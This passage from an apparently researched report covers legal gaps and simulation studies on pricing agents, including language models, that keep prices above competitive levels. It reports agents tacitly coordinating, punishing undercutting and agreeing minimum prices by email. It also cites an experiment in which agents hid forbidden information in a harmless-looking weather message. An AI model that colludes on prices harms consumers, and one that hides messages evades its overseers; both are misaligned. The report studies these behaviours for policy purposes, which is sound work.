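Donald Turner, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that no court could write a sensible order against tacit coordination. A court can't tell sellers to ignore their rivals, because competing sellers also react to each other. In the two-seller market from the start of this report, even a seller that cares only about its own profit charges more when its rival does. The court could cap the price instead, but it would need to know demand and cost and keep the cap up to date.

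As a scholar, Richard Posner argued that tacit collusion is an agreement, because a seller who raises its price is making an offer that rivals accept by following. As a judge, however, he took a narrower view of agreement in 2010. American courts now generally infer an agreement only if they find communication, shared information or something else they can forbid.

The Federal Trade Commission can sue without proving an agreement. Its claim about Amazon's Project Nessie relies on a separate law against unfair methods of competition, but private plaintiffs can't sue under that law.

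### California's AB 325

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the state to fuel companies, quotes the main provisions. A "common pricing algorithm" is any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The law makes it illegal to use or distribute one in either of these circumstances:

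- as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade
- while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends.

California's AB 325 defines "common pricing algorithm" broadly, counting even public information as competitor data, according to Alston & Bird's *California's AB 325 Prohibits Shared Pricing Algorithms and Eases Antitrust Pleading Standards* (2025). Its prohibitions are much narrower. They probably forbid little that was previously legal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*, because they require conspiracy or coercion. An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or had learned from nonpublic competitor data, without requiring proof of a conspiracy.

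The ban on conspiracies in California's AB 325 doesn't mention force, so a business can be liable without being forced to follow the algorithm. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, incorrectly says that liability applies only when a business is forced to follow it.

California's new pleading standard may matter more than either prohibition. Plaintiffs now need to describe only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. According to Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, this applies to all collusion claims under the state's antitrust law, including those that don't involve software. It should help plaintiffs who have evidence of suspicious prices but no incriminating emails reach the stage where they can demand a company's records. Federal courts follow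 their own pleading rules, so the benefit may be limited to state courts.

### New York's rental law and other bans

New York's law applies only to housing but goes further. The text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) concerns software with a "coordinating function", which means that it does all of the following:

1. It collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords.
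2. It analyses them by computer, which includes training an algorithm on them.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels to a landlord.

The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents from such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, without requiring proof that the landlord reached an understanding with anyone. It can apply even when only one landlord uses the software, because that landlord's program can collect rent data from several others.

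New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). The law covers simple software as well as AI, although HSF Kramer describes it as a ban on setting rents with AI-driven programs. A landlord may still use a program that works only from the landlord's own records. Jersey City, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle already had similar bans, according to Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*.

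### What the European Commission is doing

The Commission is conducting several cartel investigations into pricing software but has not published the details. McCallum said in March 2026 that a broad review of such software had raised "red flags" (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*). The law firm Stephenson Harwood knows of no EU infringement decision in this area so far.

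The EU also has a rule that doesn't require an agreement. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and several sellers can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published in September, list four factors for deciding whether tacit coordination has made sellers jointly dominant:

- whether they can easily reach a shared understanding of how to coordinate
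- whether they can see if the others keep to it
- whether a credible deterrent stops them from departing from it
- whether competitors or customers could upset the arrangement.

The Commission says that enforcement based on joint dominance has been rare, but that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of it. But dominance itself is lawful, so the Commission would also have to prove an abuse. The guidelines deal with abuses that exclude competitors, whereas sellers that coordinate prices mainly overcharge customers. Article 102 can also apply to excessive prices, but someone must then decide what price would have been fair, a judgment Turner thought courts could not make.

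### Three ways agents could keep prices high

The table shows how these rules apply to three arrangements. In each, we assume prices are above the competitive level and no manager has spoken to a competitor.

| Element | One pricing service that pools clients' data | Separate agents on the same model | Agents on different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sellers use the same program | Present | Disputed | Missing |
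| The program uses competitors' data | Present | Present if agents read rivals' prices | Present if agents read rivals' prices |
| Sellers exchange private information | Present, through the provider | Missing | Missing |
| Sellers agree with each other | Disputed | Missing | Missing |
| Someone coerces a seller to adopt a recommended price | Depends on the provider | Missing | Missing |

When sellers use a pricing service that pools their data, each has a contract with the provider, but American courts look for an agreement among the sellers themselves. In the suits over rental software, judges found such an agreement plausible partly because landlords gave private data to a company they knew was advising their competitors. McQuade thinks the Sherman Act is poorly suited to this kind of pricing and wants legislators to target private data in third-party software, much as California's earlier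 draft did. Such a rule would not have covered LRO, which Calder-Wang and Kim linked to higher rents, if LRO really relied little on private data.

Coercion is disputed too. A provider that makes clients justify in writing every price they reject puts pressure on them, but a court might not call that coercion.

European and British law reach this arrangement more easily. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's competition authority, the CMA, warns that a seller may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told the seller that it does. Perkins Coie reports that the CMA is investigating three hotel chains and the supplier of a data tool they used.

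Suppose two online shops each tell an agent to maximise profit, and both agents run on the same general-purpose language model. Neither agent sees the other shop's private records. The model could still be a common pricing algorithm under California law, because two sellers use it and it may look up competitors' posted prices. A legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* says that firms' "own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected", but it is unclear whether an agent with private instructions counts as a shop's own tool if it runs on a shared model.

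The shops would probably win even if the court left that question open, since there is no conspiracy or coercion. They may have picked the model because it was cheap or good, and the Cendyn ruling suggests that independently choosing the same tool is not an agreement. Their defense would be weaker if the model's developer used one shop's conversations to improve its advice to the other, because the developer would then be pooling their data.

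Landlords in New York face more risk, because an agent asked to look up rents at nearby buildings and suggest a rent arguably collects, analyses and recommends as the law describes. The main dispute would be whether reading public listings counts as collecting data "from" other landlords. An agent that sets the rent itself may fall outside the law, because the law's definition covers only programs that recommend.

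If the agents share neither a model nor private data and independently learn to keep prices high, AB 325 doesn't apply. Harrington concluded that Section 1 doesn't cover such agents either. In the EU, joint dominance is possible in principle, but the deterrence factor may be missing, as it was in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations. Sellers using programs like these could overcharge customers without meeting the Commission's test.

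The UK has the existing power best suited to agents that never agree. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Using this power doesn't make the earlier conduct illegal, so the CMA can't use it to punish the firms.

Language-model agents can also write to each other, which the programs in most pricing studies can't. If one agent proposed a price and the other accepted it, the messages would resemble the overt communication usually found in successful price-fixing cases. Such messages could be difficult to find. The CMA mentions an experiment in which agents hid forbidden information in an innocent-looking message about the weather. It is also unclear whether two agents can have a "meeting of minds" on behalf of firms whose managers knew nothing about it.

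### Proposals for closing the gap

Harrington proposes making pricing rules that punish undercutting illegal in themselves, and Calvano and his co-authors have argued for a similar approach. One reason courts look for communication is that a manager's strategy exists only in the manager's head, but an authority can read a program's code, or give the program data and see what it charges.

For example, it could run a program from the two-seller market twice, with the same demand and costs and a rival that now charges 1.67. In one run, the rival has charged 1.67 for months, and in the other, it has just cut its price from 2.08. A seller maximising its current profit would charge 1.58 both times. If the program charges 1.40 only after the recent cut, it may be punishing the rival, though it could also have treated the cut as a sign of weak demand.

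The main objection is that a ban on punishment would catch some ordinary pricing and miss some harmful pricing. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to design repricers. Models that reason before they answer often chose tit-for-tat rules, and prices in their markets were substantially higher than in the human markets. But a shop that promises to match any competitor's price also cuts its price when a competitor does, and few people would want to ban that.

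The ban could miss a harmful pricing rule that reacts less to undercutting than ordinary competition does. In Brown and MacKay's example, two sellers reach 1.50, the price that maximises their joint profit, if each charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. When the rival cuts its price by 30 cents, a seller following this rule cuts by 10 cents, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would cut by 15.

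The CMA already advises firms to audit pricing software where necessary. For language models, it suggests testing how they react to differently worded instructions and telling them explicitly not to collude. But an agent's effect on prices depends on which other agents it meets. In Musolff's model, prices stay high only when an undercutting repricer meets a resetting one, so an auditor who tested each program against a copy of itself would pass both.

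Simple programs at least allow thorough tests. The dashboard in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment could produce 67,068 pricing rules, and the researchers calculated the expected profits for every pair. An agent that reads text and remembers weeks of prices can face far too many situations for such a complete calculation.

A regulator could require agents to pass such tests and be certified before they set prices or make other market decisions. This would prevent harm that is hard to prove later, but a certificate could become outdated as soon as the developer updated the model or the seller changed its instructions. Certification would also be expensive. If only a few large developers could afford it, more competing sellers would use the same model.

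A firm that uses an agent could be held liable for whatever the agent does. UK consumer law guidance from March 2026 already treats an agent's actions like an employee's, according to Perkins Coie. A similar rule in competition law would stop a firm from blaming its software for a price-fixing message.

Holding firms responsible for their agents as they are for employees would not help when the agents never communicate, because an employee who kept prices high just by watching competitors would not have broken the law either. A stricter rule could make firms liable whenever their agents charged more than the competitive price, but a court would then have to work out what that price was. A small shop with an off-the-shelf agent would be even less able to work it out, and might be liable for prices it had no reason to suspect.

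## Experiments with learning algorithms and language-model sellers

None of the field studies above observed a general-purpose language model setting prices, though a few firms have begun to use such models this way. Delta Air Lines sets some domestic fares with generative AI, and Anthropic let its model Claude choose the prices in a small real shop. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) mention both examples in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* but consider such uses too recent to supply much public data. Researchers have therefore put software in charge of simulated sellers. These simulations are less realistic than field studies, but researchers know the competitive price exactly and can rerun a market with one thing changed.

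### Two learning programs in a simulated market

Most of these experiments use the market from the 2020 study by Calvano and his co-authors. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit. For every 100 customers, a seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells

100 × *w*(*p*) / (*w*(*p*) + *w*(*r*) + 1), where *w*(*x*) = e^(4(2 − *x*)).

The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each seller earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price of 1.47 and 33.8 at the joint-profit price of 1.92. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the seller that cut earns 41.2 and the other earns 20.0.

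Calvano and his co-authors gave each seller a Q-learning program, a trial-and-error method that dates from around 1990:

1. The program keeps a table of values. For every pair of prices the sellers might have charged last period, the table has a value for each price it could charge next.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It then moves the value of the price it charged part of the way towards the profit it earned plus the best value available in the next period, slightly discounted.
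4. It picks at random less and less often, until its choices settle.

Because the values include later profits, the program can learn that a price cut that raises profit now leads to lower prices later. The pairs reached high prices, and when one program undercut, the other cut its own price and then raised it again over several periods. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found similar behaviour with their own Q-learning pairs, whose prices ended at around 1.80, about 73% of the way from the competitive price to the price that maximises joint profit. When they forced one program to undercut for a single period, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first lost money overall.

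This seems to contradict Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who found that departing from the pattern would have been profitable. But they looked for the best departure, while Tran and Yu tested a one-period price cut. The punishment may deter simple undercutting but still leave a cleverer strategy profitable.

Critics doubted that real sellers would ever use such programs. Researchers commonly treat a pair as trained only when each program's preferred price in every situation has not changed for 100,000 periods. That would take 274 years for a shop that reprices once a day and almost a year for one that reprices every five minutes, and demand would have to stay the same throughout. A competitor could also exploit the program while it was still learning. Nearly all the early experiments also paired identical programs, which may find it unusually easy to settle on the same price.

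The result also depends on the learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other standard methods in a market for identical goods, where the competitive price is close to cost. After 10 million periods, prices had become competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB and in five of the seven with it. Pairs in which both programs learned from the rival's price reached competitive prices fastest, within 10,000 periods. That fits Wu and Zeevi's result that prices become competitive once every seller takes its rivals' prices into account.

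### Language models that nobody told to collude

A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market. Of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. It was among the most capable models available when they ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024.

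Each period, the model received its cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of prices, and its own sales and profits. It also received two files of notes it had written the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, include the demand formula or identify the rival as a program, and the two sellers could not communicate.

Fish and colleagues compared two endings for these instructions. The "profit prompt" repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The "sales prompt" encouraged bolder experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods per run. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 with the sales prompt. The profit prompt led to much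 higher prices, sometimes even above the joint-profit price, and to total profits close to the maximum.

The added reminder gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a lower price would sell more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either prompt. The wording seems to have changed which strategies the model considered. A third prompt, which stated that earlier profit was better than later profit, produced almost the same average price as the sales prompt. Fish and colleagues note that perfectly rational sellers should charge less when they discount the future, and that people did so in a laboratory experiment. Instead, the model's plans mentioned price wars more often than they had with the sales prompt.

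In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Two sellers that both kept their prices at 1.79 would have earned 32.5 each, but the average profit was 27.2. In many runs, prices must have been unequal, unsteady or so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits.

The results were weaker when Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model well behind the frontier by then. The profit prompt again produced higher prices than the sales prompt, and 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price. But the average price with the sales prompt was below the competitive price. Language models therefore do not always price above the competitive level under neutral instructions.

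High prices could also be left over from a high first guess, because models often begin by testing extreme prices. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying pricing agents, tested this by starting both sellers within 5 cents of the competitive price. The paper reports that tacit collusion still emerged, even with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which is small compared with frontier models.

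### Whether the models punish undercutting

Fish and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the models' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they rewound each run to an early period, replaced the model's plan with a warning about price wars, and let the model set the next price. The warning raised the price by 0.039 on average, while plans about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. In both cases they also erased the model's other notes, which might have moved prices on its own but would not explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

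The model's written text therefore affects its prices, although the effect, 0.039, is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. But collusion requires someone to punish undercutting, and a seller that avoids price wars may not be willing to start one.

The evidence that GPT-4 did so is thin. With the profit prompt, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the sales prompt, it was only about 0.2 cents lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But by Tran and Yu's calculation, a seller maximizing only its current profit would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 3 to 4 cents. GPT-4's measured response was smaller, although random variation in prices may have made it look weaker than it was.

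Tran and Yu tested whether sellers punish undercutting. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to undercut for one period, and compared the other seller's next prices with those in the original. Of the nine models they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished the undercutting, matching a 10% cut in full. Most of the models that wrote about price wars did not engage in one.

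Some of the high prices came from cruder behavior, such as sensitivity to the currency unit. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, priced far above the joint-profit level in one currency and almost exactly at it in another. The two currencies differed only by a factor of ten in all costs and prices, which should not have affected how far its prices were from that level.

By Harrington's definition, most of these prices are supracompetitive but not collusive. Without punishment, a rival with better software could profit by undercutting them, so they may not last. GPT-5.2 is a worrying exception because it was also the most capable model that Tran and Yu tested on pricing. Still, it looked like a cartel in only two of eight sessions, and the newer GPT-5.5 behaved competitively in a simulated trading market.

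### What reinforcement learning teaches a seller

A firm could go further and train a model on its own results. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Tran and Yu used it to train Qwen3-0.6B, which is far smaller than frontier models, against three kinds of rival. They then let two copies of the trained model compete. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

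| Rival during training | Extra profit, as a share of the maximum | Response to a 10-cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | 10% | None |
| A program that copies the model's last price | 96% | None |
| A program that cheats by undercutting | 96% | 10 cents |

"Extra profit" means profit above the competitive level, and the maximum is what two sellers earn at the joint-profit price. Against its own copy, the model learned to add about 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did. Against the copying program, it learned that cutting its price always ended up reducing its profit, so it kept its price high. But it never learned to retaliate, because it never had a reason to against that rival. Two sellers trained this way could exploit each other, although their profits look the same as those of the pair that retaliates.

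Even the model that trained against a cheater deterred price cuts only weakly. It learned to match cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. A long price war would have deterred the cheater better, but the model hardly ever tried one, so it could not learn that the strategy was profitable. Q-learning programs did learn this strategy, slowly, because they try every price.

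The training partner therefore matters as much as the method. An agent trained against copies of itself may learn a harmless markup rule, while one trained on records of a price war might learn to retaliate.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how the number of sellers affects prices. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model they could run on their own computers, though it was well behind the most capable models. They told each seller to treat profit in the next round as worth 95% as much as the same profit in the current round.

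Keppo and colleagues ran each market ten times and stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Two sellers reached this point after 195 rounds on average, three after 208 and four after 542. Five sellers never did within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues treat reaching this point as the onset of sustained collusion, but the rule measures only whether prices are close together. Two sellers that considered only the current round also met it, at the competitive price. It is also harder for five prices to stay close together than for two.

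Keppo and colleagues compare all the prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. *Who Leads and Who Collects* gives 1.33 for four sellers with the same demand figures, and the same formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Increase over the right competitive price | Share of the way to the joint-profit price |
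|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Coordination weakens beyond three sellers, as the standard theory predicts. Three sellers charged exactly the joint-profit price. The five sellers that "never colluded" still charged at least 15% more than competing sellers would, based on the lowest price in the final round.

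Four sellers can also do much better than this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested each model in 20 runs of 200 periods, with four copies of it as the sellers in Calvano's market. All the models came from their providers' cheapest tier and used the minimum reasoning setting, so none was near the frontier.

| Model | Share of the possible extra profit that four copies captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
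| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano earned no extra profit because it charged more than the joint-profit price and lost too many customers. In these experiments, the choice of model affected prices at least as much as adding sellers did, so the number of sellers at which coordination breaks down for one model does little to predict the number for another.

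### Sellers that differ from each other

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile because real sellers differ. They gave two sellers unequal patience or unequal access to data, first with the DeepSeek model and then with GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025. The figures are average prices in a market where the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.92.

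| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one counting only the current round | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both counting only the current round | 1.47 | 1.05 |

With the DeepSeek model, either difference removed more than half of the price increase. In the runs with unequal data, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at 1.60 and did not respond to attempts to raise prices, so the other undercut it. This gives some support to remedies that restrict data, such as RealPage's settlement. However, that settlement leaves advertised rents available, while this seller saw no rival prices.

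Keppo and colleagues say that the GPT-5-mini results follow the same pattern because differences between sellers lowered prices there too. But two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31, far above the joint-profit price. At that price, each would earn about 24, hardly more than at the competitive price. When the copies differed in patience, the price fell to 2.00, at which each would earn about 33. The difference moved the sellers closer to the most profitable price, and customers still paid 36% more than the competitive price. When both copies cared only about the current round, they charged almost no more than cost and earned a tenth of what competing sellers would. GPT-5-mini evidently had trouble finding a sensible price, so it is a poor test of whether differences prevent coordination.

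When the DeepSeek model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices stayed between 1.51 and 1.58 and never settled. Keppo and colleagues suggest that encouraging different kinds of pricing software could protect customers. But the experiment lasted 1,000 rounds, which is very short for a Q-learning program, so it can't show whether the pair would eventually have coordinated.

Pairing models of different sizes did not help customers. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one took more than twice as long to settle, but the two still reached a price of 1.78. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

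*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested markets that mixed models from different providers. On average, mixed markets were no less profitable for sellers than uniform ones. Only the market with one copy of each of the four models was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. Mixtures with Gemini were more collusive than uniform markets of their component models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and kept it high. Claude had the opposite effect because it opened lower and lowered its price when its rivals did. Two copies of GPT-5 nano were enough to stop any market from settling.

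In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano. Gemini raised prices, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Gemini responded to new undercutting only about one time in five. An authority that looked for the most profitable firm would therefore find one that followed the price increases, not the one that started them.

Experiments in which sellers choose quantities rather than prices give similar results. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which two language-model sellers divided two products between them without communicating. Each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, so the division may partly be sensible specialisation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that, in a market of this kind, pairs of small, fast models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reached broadly similar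 levels of collusion whether or not both sellers used the same model.

### How the seller sets up its agent

Two firms with the same model can still use it differently. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in their market for identical goods. In one, similar to Fish and colleagues' design, the model read the full price history and set a new price every period. Two sellers with this set-up kept prices high. In the other, the model read a summary of its own past profits every 25 periods and returned a probability for each possible price. The seller drew its prices from these probabilities until the next update. Two sellers using this method moved towards the competitive price, because each failed attempt at a high price made the model favour lower ones.

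The second set-up is also cheaper because the firm consults the model much less often, so a shop selling low-value goods might choose it just to save money. Bichler and colleagues also mixed set-ups within a market. In some of these markets, one seller held a high price, its rival learned to stay just below, and the first occasionally cut its own price to win back some sales. Prices never settled but stayed above cost, much as they did on Amazon when repricers that reset their prices competed with repricers that undercut.

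Firms can also let software improve the instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model read the records of several two-seller markets and rewrite a strategy note that both sellers shared. After three rounds, prices were steadier and the sellers divided the profit more evenly, though their total profit barely changed. The improvement also held in markets with different demand. The revised notes included advice to keep a stable discount relative to the other seller and avoid identical prices.

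Here, a single optimiser received both sellers' results and wrote one note for both, so it resembled a shared provider more than two independent firms. A firm that optimised only its own instructions might learn to undercut its rival instead. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and its rival the sales prompt, the rival charged less and earned more.

Experiments disagree on whether it helps to tell agents not to collude, as the UK's competition authority suggests:

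- For GPT-5-mini, the instruction brought prices down almost to cost in most of Keppo and colleagues' tests. Profits nearly disappeared, so a firm would be unlikely to keep it.
- For DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning reduced prices but left some above the competitive level, as Garra found.
- In the quantity experiment with three providers' models, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

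Garra also subtracted expected damages for overcharging from the sellers' profits. This brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level, but a court would need to know that level to calculate the damages.

### People and new sellers

A seller who still sets prices by hand could disrupt a group of agents. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study this mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, without testing any particular language model. In their model, *N* sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, customers pay at most 1, and the cheapest seller gets every sale. The agents use strategies that none of them would gain by changing alone. The person uses any method that, over time, earns about as much as the best fixed price would have.

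Suppose ten agents all charge 1, so each earns 0.10 per round, and they threaten to charge 0.10 forever if anyone undercuts. An agent that undercuts would then earn at most about 0.10 per round afterwards, so it would have no lasting gain. If a person experiments with lower prices anyway, the agents carry out their threat and the price falls to about 0.10.

Agents can design threats that keep the price higher than this, but only up to a limit. If one seller whose profit is no higher than the median switches to pricing by hand, the average price for *N* sellers can't stay above roughly (1 + ln *N*)/*N*. This limit is 0.06 for a hundred sellers and 0.33 for ten, but 0.85 for two, which rules out very little. If *M* sellers price by hand, the limit is *M*/e^(*M*−1) however many agents there are, so five of them would bring the price below 0.10.

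Collina and colleagues also show that agents can keep prices high if they recognise which sellers are people and adapt to them. The result further depends on the person trying lower prices. People who seldom change their prices, like the hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study, would keep a high price.

Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices, and this lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages did. With both prompts, prices fell below the competitive level for that market. A real entrant wouldn't price at random for long, so its entry would probably lower prices less.

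In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), new sellers had the opposite effect and would have raised what customers paid, at least for the ten periods after they arrived. The pilot used GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in any of these pricing experiments. In three of five markets, two copies of the model settled in a band around the joint-profit price within 23 periods. The researchers then replaced one copy in each of these three markets with a fresh one that had no notes, and ran each market for ten more periods. Both prices were in the band in only 9 of those 30 periods, mostly because the newcomer opened near the price ceiling in its instructions.

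### What the simulated markets leave out

Nearly all these pricing experiments use Calvano's demand formula, usually with the same numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same results from a dozen different markets would be. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. But Calvano's market has been in published papers since 2020, and newer models may have learned about it in training. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that academic papers on collusion influence how models set prices.

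The simulated customers are also passive. They compare all prices effortlessly and respond only to today's prices. They never haggle, wait for a sale or avoid a shop that overcharged them last month, though buyer agents could do all three. The sellers never run out of stock, and their costs do not change. In a real market, a rival might cut its price to clear old stock, and a seller's agent would have to guess whether to respond.

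In most of the experiments, the sellers also can't leave the market, change their instructions or switch to a different model. Real firms can, and the results from mixed markets suggest that this could matter a lot. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, so firms in a market of Gemini sellers would all end up with DeepSeek if each switched to the model that earned the most there. Four DeepSeek sellers captured only 24% of the possible extra profit, compared with 72% for four Gemini sellers.

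## Trials of markets where agents both buy and sell

The pricing simulations used a formula to represent customers. A few real customers now have agents shop for them. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that AI agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 that Stripe processed over the same period in 2025, when its total was $40 billion. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share at one order in 6,150.

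The two figures roughly agree, because agents place larger orders. In Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers shops that use the company's fraud-prevention service, agents' orders averaged $218 and direct purchases averaged $98. At those averages, agents who place one order in 6,150 would account for about one dollar in 2,800 of sales.

The growth figures are more impressive but less informative. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify reported that agent sales had grown 3.3 times since the previous Black Friday, but nobody has put a dollar figure on those sales (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). Agent traffic on the commercetools platform quadrupled in a month, but that figure measures visits rather than orders (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*). The multiples probably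 vary so widely because the starting points were tiny and the definitions differ.

Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026, and by the last week of November Muse was placing 53% of the agent orders that Forter counted. Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT 18%. About 80% of agent orders went through a store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in forms as a person would. The rest used a protocol through which the store hands its checkout to the agent. Either way, the agent normally pays the posted price. It also can't compare every store, because some keep outside agents away. Amazon is one, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

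### What agents may decide alone

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of trading agents, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent only gives advice. At the second, it carries out approved kinds of transaction while people handle the exceptions. At the third, it transacts within general rules and people periodically review the results. At the fourth, people set only broad goals and limits.

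Shopping agents mostly seem to work at the middle two levels. OpenAI's Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, and the caution of the rest seems reasonable. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion.

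Merchants' agents usually have less freedom to set prices. Bichler and colleagues describe agents, offered by suppliers, that connect to a shop's stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for an operator to approve. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has given them more control. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's Project Vend, an office shop where Claude set the prices, was a similar trial. Both used real money, but the customers were people and the shops had no rival agents to coordinate with.

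Trade with agents on both sides is even rarer. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of over $3 million on Virtuals, a cryptocurrency platform for AI agents.

### Three trials compared

Three trials come closer to agent-run commerce. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, where buyer agents exchange messages with businesses' agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several models operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year.

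| Trial | Buyers | Money | Messages between sellers | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Agents for invented customers | Simulated | None; sellers answered customers | Came from menus written in advance |
| Project Deal | Agents for 69 real people | Real in one of four runs | Everyone used a shared channel | Depended on which model haggled |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Simulated customers | Simulated | Email | Sellers sometimes agreed a minimum price, then undercut it |

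None of the three trials combines buyer agents with competing sellers that keep changing their prices for the same product. A test of price coordination in agent-run commerce would need both.

### How buyer agents change the gain from undercutting

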